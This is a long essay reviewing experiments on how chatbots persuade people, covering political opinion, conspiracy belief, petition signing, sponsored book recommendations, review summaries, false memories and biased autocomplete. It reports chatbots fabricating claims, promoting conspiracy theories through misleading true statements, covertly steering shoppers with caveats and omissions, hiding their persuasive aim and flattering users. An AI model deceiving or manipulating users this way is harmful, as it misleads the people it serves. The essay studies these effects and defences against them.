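Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion 2.9 points further than the message did, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. By these figures, the message moved opinion about 7 points and conversation moved it a little over 10.

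The dialogue's advantage in the political experiment could come partly from extra material, since seven exchanges hold much more argument than 200 words. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, made a similar comparison with people who believed a conspiracy theory. One group had a full dialogue with a model that argued against the theory. Another got a single message, tailored to the reasons they had given for believing it. The message was about 79% as effective as the dialogue. The remaining gap could have been chance, though the back-and-forth may add something.

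### Packing in claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced a shift of 8.3 points. The most effective, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points. Two well-known campaigning techniques did worse than the plain instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions, listens at length and swaps personal stories.

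The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the versions they tested. Giving the model a participant's opening opinion, or details such as age and party, mattered much less, adding only 0.4 points on average.

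Chatbots that made more factual claims were often less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts and evidence. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more claims runs out of true ones and starts making things up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can sway voters in either direction* (2026). The invented claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly further but its persuasiveness did not rise.

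The researchers also tried to make a chatbot more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The researchers estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of the methods they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

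### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used the method during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They had models argue for one candidate or another with more than 5,800 people, and about a ballot measure with 500 more, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. The researchers randomly assigned the model's side. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

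Chatbots that openly argued for a candidate or ballot measure changed voters' views, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about a candidate's personality. The chatbots also raised support more among a candidate's opponents than among existing supporters, though supporters have less room to move on a 0–100 scale. The largest shifts, more than 10 points, came on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Voters probably had weaker prior views on it than on the candidates, which would make them easier to persuade.

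Lin and colleagues found that the models argued mostly with relevant facts and evidence and used little sophisticated psychology. This alone does not show which part of the models' approach worked. In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. A chatbot can therefore mislead one side's audience more than the other's even if no one asked it to.

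### Debaters, canvassers and an AI slowed to human speed

If a large number of facts persuades people, an AI that can produce a page of them in a second should be more persuasive than a human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports three experiments on ten British policy questions. Participants chatted with either an AI or a person, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from online survey workers to elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

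| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Survey workers who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

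The researchers then made the AI's replies slower and shorter. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When its replies were limited to roughly 51 words and took roughly 92 seconds, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by roughly half as much.

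This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it says. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because the restriction changed length, speed and content together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. But the slowed AI, with 12 claims, was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who appear from the study's figures to have made only about five per conversation, so a good debater may persuade more with each claim.

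*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the individual results varied much more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, some of the studies used models as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages.

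Tadepalli infers from the wide spread of results that newer models in live conversation are now more persuasive than people. That may well be right, but the meta-analysis can't establish it. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the type of model, the format and the topic separately, none made a statistically significant difference. Together they explained 82% of the variation, but with only 12 estimates, several factors combined will often appear to explain a lot. For current models, the direct contest with debaters is better evidence than the pooled average.

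### Taking the evidence out

Persuasion tends to increase with the number of claims a chatbot makes, but removing the claims is a better test of whether they cause it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran this test. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then chatted with a model that argued against it. Among participants who got the standard version of the model, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0–100 scale. Other participants got a version with one element changed.

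| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told they are in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The no-evidence version still told people that the theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and on the harm that conspiracy theories do. About a third of the effect remained. Some of that may have come from answering the same question twice, since in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

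The arguments don't seem to depend on the authority of AI, either. AIhub reports that in a separate study by some of the same researchers, the arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

The experiment may have missed a real difference between the other versions, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. This limit matters when judging whether people can protect themselves by knowing what a chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning people before the conversation cut the effect by about 46%. A cut of that size would be 5 points here, which *Just the Facts* could easily have missed, so the two results may not conflict.

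These experiments suggest that when a chatbot argues openly, it changes beliefs largely through the claims it states. In the terms used for the savings reply, most of the change would be a perlocutionary effect of assertion, with a fairly small effect beyond assertion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Someone persuaded in this third way would be moved by the impression that there is a lot to be said for the view, not by accepting any particular claim, and might not remember a single figure afterwards. That would be an effect beyond what the chatbot asserts, even though its many assertions produced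 it, and researchers can't distinguish it from the other two by counting claims.

Participants were not checking the claims carefully. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people can't tell good claims from bad ones, a chatbot should be able to argue them into a false belief as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

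The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained to drop its safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by a similar amount, 12.1 points. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, and it tried to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time when asked. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory, and told them they might be right, as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

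In the first experiment, arguing against the conspiracy theory had one advantage over arguing for it. It persuaded fewer people, but moved them further: 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the chatbot argued for the theory. The chatbot that promoted the theory mostly persuaded people that there might be something in it.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points and left debunking roughly as effective as before, at 11 points. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

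The remaining effect is the part most relevant to misleading by implication. Under the truth-only instruction, only 6% of the claims for the conspiracy theories were plainly false, according to fact-checks. The model could still select suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true statements so that they implied a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. The savings reply did much the same, but it never stated its false conclusion, while these models openly argued for theirs.

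Whether a model does any of this depends on how its developer built it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14 points. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though a smaller share of its claims for the theories were false (about 41%, compared with 89%).

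Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes, was complete, and began with an admission of deceit. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment are unlikely to get a similar correction.

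### How long the changes last

After a month, people seem to keep less than half of the change in their views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the first of the *Levers* experiments. In the election experiments, about a third remained.

The effects had mostly faded in the longest follow-up, in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants the same policy questions again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

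The fading matters less when people act soon after the conversation, since a shift that lasts a week can still affect a vote held a few days later. Some of the effect also lasts for months, which suggests that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

### From opinions to actions

All the effects described so far are changes in what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured what people did (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In two experiments, 14,779 adults in the UK gave 17,950 responses about real petitions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of the petitions. The control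 group talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers counted only those who finished. The models argued visibly for the petition but had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so the persuasion was slightly less open than in the election experiments. The researchers debriefed participants afterwards.

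In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organization behind the petition, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when offered the chance to switch to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses and newer models, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 points.

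More surprisingly, the researchers found no clear relationship between how much a conversation changed people's opinions and how much it changed their actions. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the conversation, combining five models with three types of instruction. If people signed the petition because the chatbot had changed their minds, the versions that increased support for it the most should also have increased signing the most. But the correlation between the two increases was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18, again not distinguishable from zero.

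The difference between changing opinions and getting signatures was clearest when the chatbot gave facts. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two raised signing about equally. In the second, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the chatbot helped people plan exactly when and how they would act, by 20.6 when it led them from shared values to increasingly specific commitments, and by 23.7 when it could mix all the techniques. The versions of the chatbot from which people said they had learned the most changed opinions the most, but got no more signatures than the others.

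Even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16 points, so the results don't show that facts are useless for getting people to act. Although no correlation was found, an estimate from eight strategies is too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The correlation also compares versions of the conversation rather than people, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

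The split is believable because the opinion changes came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Someone who has disapproved of factory farming for years doesn't need more evidence against it, but may never have come across a petition at the right moment. Campaigners distinguish between persuading people and mobilizing them.

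In terms of speech act theory, these chatbots relied mostly on assertions to change opinions, but to get signatures they also used directives, such as requests and suggestions. A person can follow a directive without accepting any new claim as true. All eight strategies included an instruction to get the participant to sign, which may be why their effects on signing differed so little, while their effects on opinion ranged from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation. No chatbot simply mentioned the petition and asked participants to sign. If such a chatbot had raised signing by 12 points, most of the effect would have come from the invitation rather than the arguments.

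In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

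In that experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to give facts about what a donation would achieve rather than how bad the problem was. So information may move people to act when it is about the action. The experiment tested no other strategy, though, and participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything, including how much it had helped them make a concrete plan. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

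The conspiracy experiments also found a gap between opinion and action, though a more encouraging one. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok had raised private belief by more than 20 points, but it raised the share who would post in favour by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more cautious about saying doubtful things in public than about half-believing them.

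In these results, individuals whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their posting intentions more, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.41, so belief and action are probably better described as linked than as "uncorrelated". Changing someone's mind makes an action somewhat more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people who already agree may act without any change in belief.

In studies of perlocutionary effects, a survey of opinions can't replace a record of what people did, because a chatbot could produce thousands of signatures without changing anyone's opinion.

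### What paid, assigned conversations cannot show

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. The experiments above measure acceptance and ensure reception by paying participants. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one user in a hundred has one, the average user moves by a tenth of a point. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot that argued only when the topic came up naturally shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single assigned, openly persuasive conversation.

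Another problem is that people in the control groups mostly talked about cats, recycling or some other neutral topic, whereas people outside the laboratory hear arguments all the time. A voter who didn't discuss housing policy with a chatbot might have read a leaflet about it, and a campaign that uses a persuasive chatbot may face an opponent who uses one too.

The actions were also small. Signing a petition takes a few minutes and an email address, and participants donated from a £1 bonus they had only just received. Neither provides much evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to change their vote, refuse a vaccine or empty a savings account.

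Participants in these experiments could generally see that the chatbot was taking a side, and could discount what it said. A shopper whose chatbot quietly favours a sponsor's product has no such cue. The chatbot might influence what the shopper chooses with very few claims, because it also decides which products the shopper sees.

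## Experiments on influence through selection, emphasis and suggestion

A shopping chatbot usually describes several products at once, so it can favour one through what it writes about the others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much this changes what people choose.

### Sponsored books

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it after the study. Most didn't know that the software had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

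| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

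Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The neutral and promoting chatbots had the same interface and both showed sponsored books first, so the 34-point difference between them comes from what the models wrote. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot produced only a 4-point increase, which could be chance. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no reliable differences between them.

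Only 22% of people who talked to the promoting chatbot said they noticed any bias. Those who noticed it usually named the right books, so the low scores come mostly from people who never suspected anything.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, but that seems too strong, because about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to their book, and books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The result suggests that people liked the books they were steered to about as much as others liked theirs, and that none of the groups liked their books very much. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked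 to a promoting chatbot.

The stakes were also low, and the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would probably check a second source.

### How true sentences can steer a choice

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' descriptions into eleven sales strategies and compared how often each appeared for sponsored and other books. The openly promoting chatbot used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and links to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. It used caveats and warnings 55 points more often for the other books, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare.

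Caveats about rival books were the strongest predictor of a reader choosing a sponsored book. With the other strategies equal, a conversation was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the model attached caveats to every rival and to no sponsored book than if it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for links to the reader's tastes.

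These figures are associations, because the models chose their own strategies as each conversation developed. A reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the model to dismiss the others. The analysis also can't show whether lavish praise works, because the models praised nearly every sponsored book.

Suppose a reader asks for a mystery set by the sea and mentions liking a strong sense of place. The reply reads:

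> Book A follows a harbour pilot who finds a body under the ice. You said you like a strong sense of place, and the port features in every chapter. Book B is a mystery set on an island. Book C is a clever whodunnit, but it starts slowly and runs to 480 pages, so it may not suit everyone.

Suppose every sentence is true, but Book A is 510 pages long and starts just as slowly, and readers rate Book B highest of the three.

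The caveat about Book C leads the reader to conclude that Book A is shorter or faster. The conditions attached to Account B in the savings reply work in a similar way.

The description of Book B misleads by saying too little. Grice gave the example of a teacher whose reference for a philosophy student says only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. The reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy, since the teacher would otherwise have said more. Someone reading the book reply likewise infers that Book B has little to recommend it. The remark about the port adds to this impression by presenting a sense of place as a strength of Book A, when the island in Book B might be described just as well.

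A reviewer could cancel the implicature about Book C by adding that Book A is longer. Book B has no equally simple fix, because the reviewer would have to work out what a fair description would have included.

In the actual conversations, plausible claims about a book's reputation that the catalogue couldn't confirm were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Some of the chatbot's influence therefore came through ordinary assertion, and some of those assertions may have been false. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a chatbot restricted to verifiable statements, which would have shown how much influence selective emphasis has by itself.

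When the models had to hide their aim, they cut back on some strategies more than others. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8 and the gap in personal appeals halved, but the gap in caveats fell only from 55 points to 38. Perhaps the models kept using caveats because a warning about a slow opening looks like honest advice.

The experiment also fixed the share of sponsored books on display, so it couldn't measure the effect of leaving rivals out altogether. According to an article on the economics site ProMarket, chatbots that recommend products influence people through exposure and framing rather than deception in the narrow sense. Leaving a product out is harder to detect than describing it without enthusiasm, because the reply contains no sentence about it to examine.

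### Summaries that change the tone of a review

A summary leaves things out, which can change the tone even if everything it keeps is accurate. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The customer called the tablet fun, light and attractive, and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because of its poor storage and battery. GPT-3.5's summary briefly mentioned the apps and customization, then listed the faults and the return. All of the summary's points came from the review, but a model that classified the tone of each text rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

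The four models tested changed the tone of product reviews and news interviews in about 22% of summaries. A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after reading the original review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. The increase is therefore 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms.

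The purchase experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers picked summaries that had changed the tone of the review drastically, for example from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, such reversals made up only about 2% to 4% of product-review summaries, depending on the model, and the models more often toned a positive review down to neutral. The experiment is evidence that reversing the tone changes what people say they would buy, but not that AI summaries generally increase sales. The direction of the change in tone also varies, as *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were too positive, most of all for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

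The effect looks much smaller in a real market. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran an experiment with 152,634 visitors to a car-sales site in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some visitors saw review summaries that listed strengths and weaknesses, while others saw only the strengths. When the summaries had no AI label, visitors who saw only strengths asked for a dealer appointment for 2.7% of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.5% for the balanced version. They bought 85 cars, compared with 70, a difference that could be due to chance. Buyers at these prices have good reason to read further and talk to the dealer before they pay, which gives them opportunities to learn about the weaknesses.

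### Leading questions and false memories

Questions can mislead people through their presuppositions. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that witnesses to a filmed car accident estimated different speeds depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted". *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test, which Loftus helped conduct, of the same kind of influence from chatbots.

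Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, so the question presupposed a car that didn't exist.

One group answered questions on a written form, a second answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The control group skipped this stage. All four groups then took a memory test.

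| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with a language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The written form and the scripted chatbot only asked questions, but people who answered them had at least twice as many false memories as the control group on the same day. This is good evidence for an effect of presupposition. Results for the scripted chatbot and the form did not differ reliably.

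The researchers had instructed the chatbot with a language model to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, it confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. Because the chatbot made false assertions as well as flattering people, the extra false memories in that group don't show an effect beyond assertion.

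The false memories lasted at least a week. The control group made more mistakes as time passed, and the gap between it and the language-model group shrank from about 1.3 false memories to 0.8.

### Autocomplete

Autocomplete software proposes the next words of the user's own text, whereas a chatbot addresses its replies to the user. If the user accepts a suggestion, any claim in it becomes the user's claim.

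In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for half of these people and oppose it for the other half.

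Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good for society. When asked for their own opinion afterwards, 45% said it was good, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Convenience doesn't seem to explain the difference in what they wrote, since assisted writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned toward the assistant's view.

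Some of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant typed "In my view", the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

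In the first experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. The AI autocomplete assistant moved its users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

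This comparison comes unusually close to isolating an effect beyond assertion. If the arguments were the same, the extra shift in views must have come from how people encountered them. But a writer deciding whether to accept each suggestion may have read it more carefully than someone skimming a list, which could explain part of the difference.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Their results suggest that people can be influenced by words they don't adopt, though these participants may have differed from the others to begin with.

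The second experiment used a newer model and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure each person's change directly. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not.

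Most participants said the assistant hadn't influenced them, and about three-quarters found its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That wording may exaggerate how many missed the bias, since a person can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues had used the same wording and found that people noticed the bias more often when they disagreed with the assistant. About 30% of those who disagreed said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

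*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how autocomplete influences writers. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying each one's writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. With autocomplete, a suggestion appears about two seconds into a pause, before they have finished thinking, and they begin judging whether they agree with it instead. They then develop the suggested idea, often in their own words. Seeing a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for words the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

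This would explain how people who reject every suggestion can still be influenced. Someone who declines a suggested sentence about cyberbullying has still spent a few seconds thinking about it, and may have forgotten the point about distant relatives they were about to make. The evidence for this account is stronger for what people write than for what they believe afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several theories could explain the change in attitudes. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

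### Whether awareness protects people

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others just after. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes, although the researchers had expected warnings to help.

Warnings have worked much better against open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, reports two studies in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that argued about politics. Before the conversation, some read a few sentences explaining that language models may have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Reading this took under a minute and cut the change in attitudes by about half. In the second study, some participants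 also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference.

The effect of a warning depends on what people learn from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different notices. Without a notice, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated made no difference (13.1 points). Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, reduced the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw this notice reported arguing back more in their heads.

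The autocomplete warnings may therefore have failed because of their content. Participants learned that the assistant was biased, which could sound like a technical flaw, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants learned that a model might be trying to change their minds. Science News compares one of the autocomplete warnings to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

The book experiment suggests that content is not the whole explanation. Participants in the labelled group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and could see which ones, yet 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled group. That difference could be due to chance. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, and the study was designed to detect differences of around 10 points. Participants may have seen the label and not minded, because a sponsored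 novel can still be a good one. Even so, the study would very likely have detected a reduction by half, as in the political experiments.

A more convincing explanation is that people can resist an argument more easily than an omission or an interruption. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for denser housing can discount its claims and think of objections. A reader who knows that Book A is sponsored can discount the praise for it, but still doesn't know what a fair description of Book B would have included. Similarly, a writer who has been warned that an assistant is biased doesn't thereby recover the idea that its suggestion interrupted.

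The second autocomplete experiment may also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings by chance, because it divided 1,097 people among several groups. Testing the explanation properly would require randomly assigning people to argue with a chatbot or write with a biased assistant, and giving both groups the same warning.

Labels can have different effects at different stages of a decision. On the car-sales site, labelling a balanced summary as AI-generated increased appointment requests from 2.5% to 3.0% of cars viewed but cut purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that buyers trusted the AI to have read many reviews and so took the weaknesses it listed more seriously. On summaries that listed only strengths, where buyers most needed protection, the label barely changed purchases, with 87 when it was shown and 85 when it was not.

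General knowledge of AI protects people less than the short warnings might lead one to expect. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI were slightly less influenced by a biased model. In the robbery experiment, however, people more familiar with AI technology formed more false memories, while those more familiar with chatbots formed fewer. Neither study randomly assigned knowledge of AI, so other differences between participants could explain both results.

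Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, but they tested the warning only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They didn't test whether it would also make people resist a chatbot correcting a false belief.

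## Experiments on agreement, flattery and emotional appeals

A chatbot's reply can change what someone believes or does while making almost no factual claims. It may tell them they did the right thing, sympathize with them, or beg them to keep talking. Much of this consists of what Searle called expressives and directives.

### Agreement after a quarrel

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

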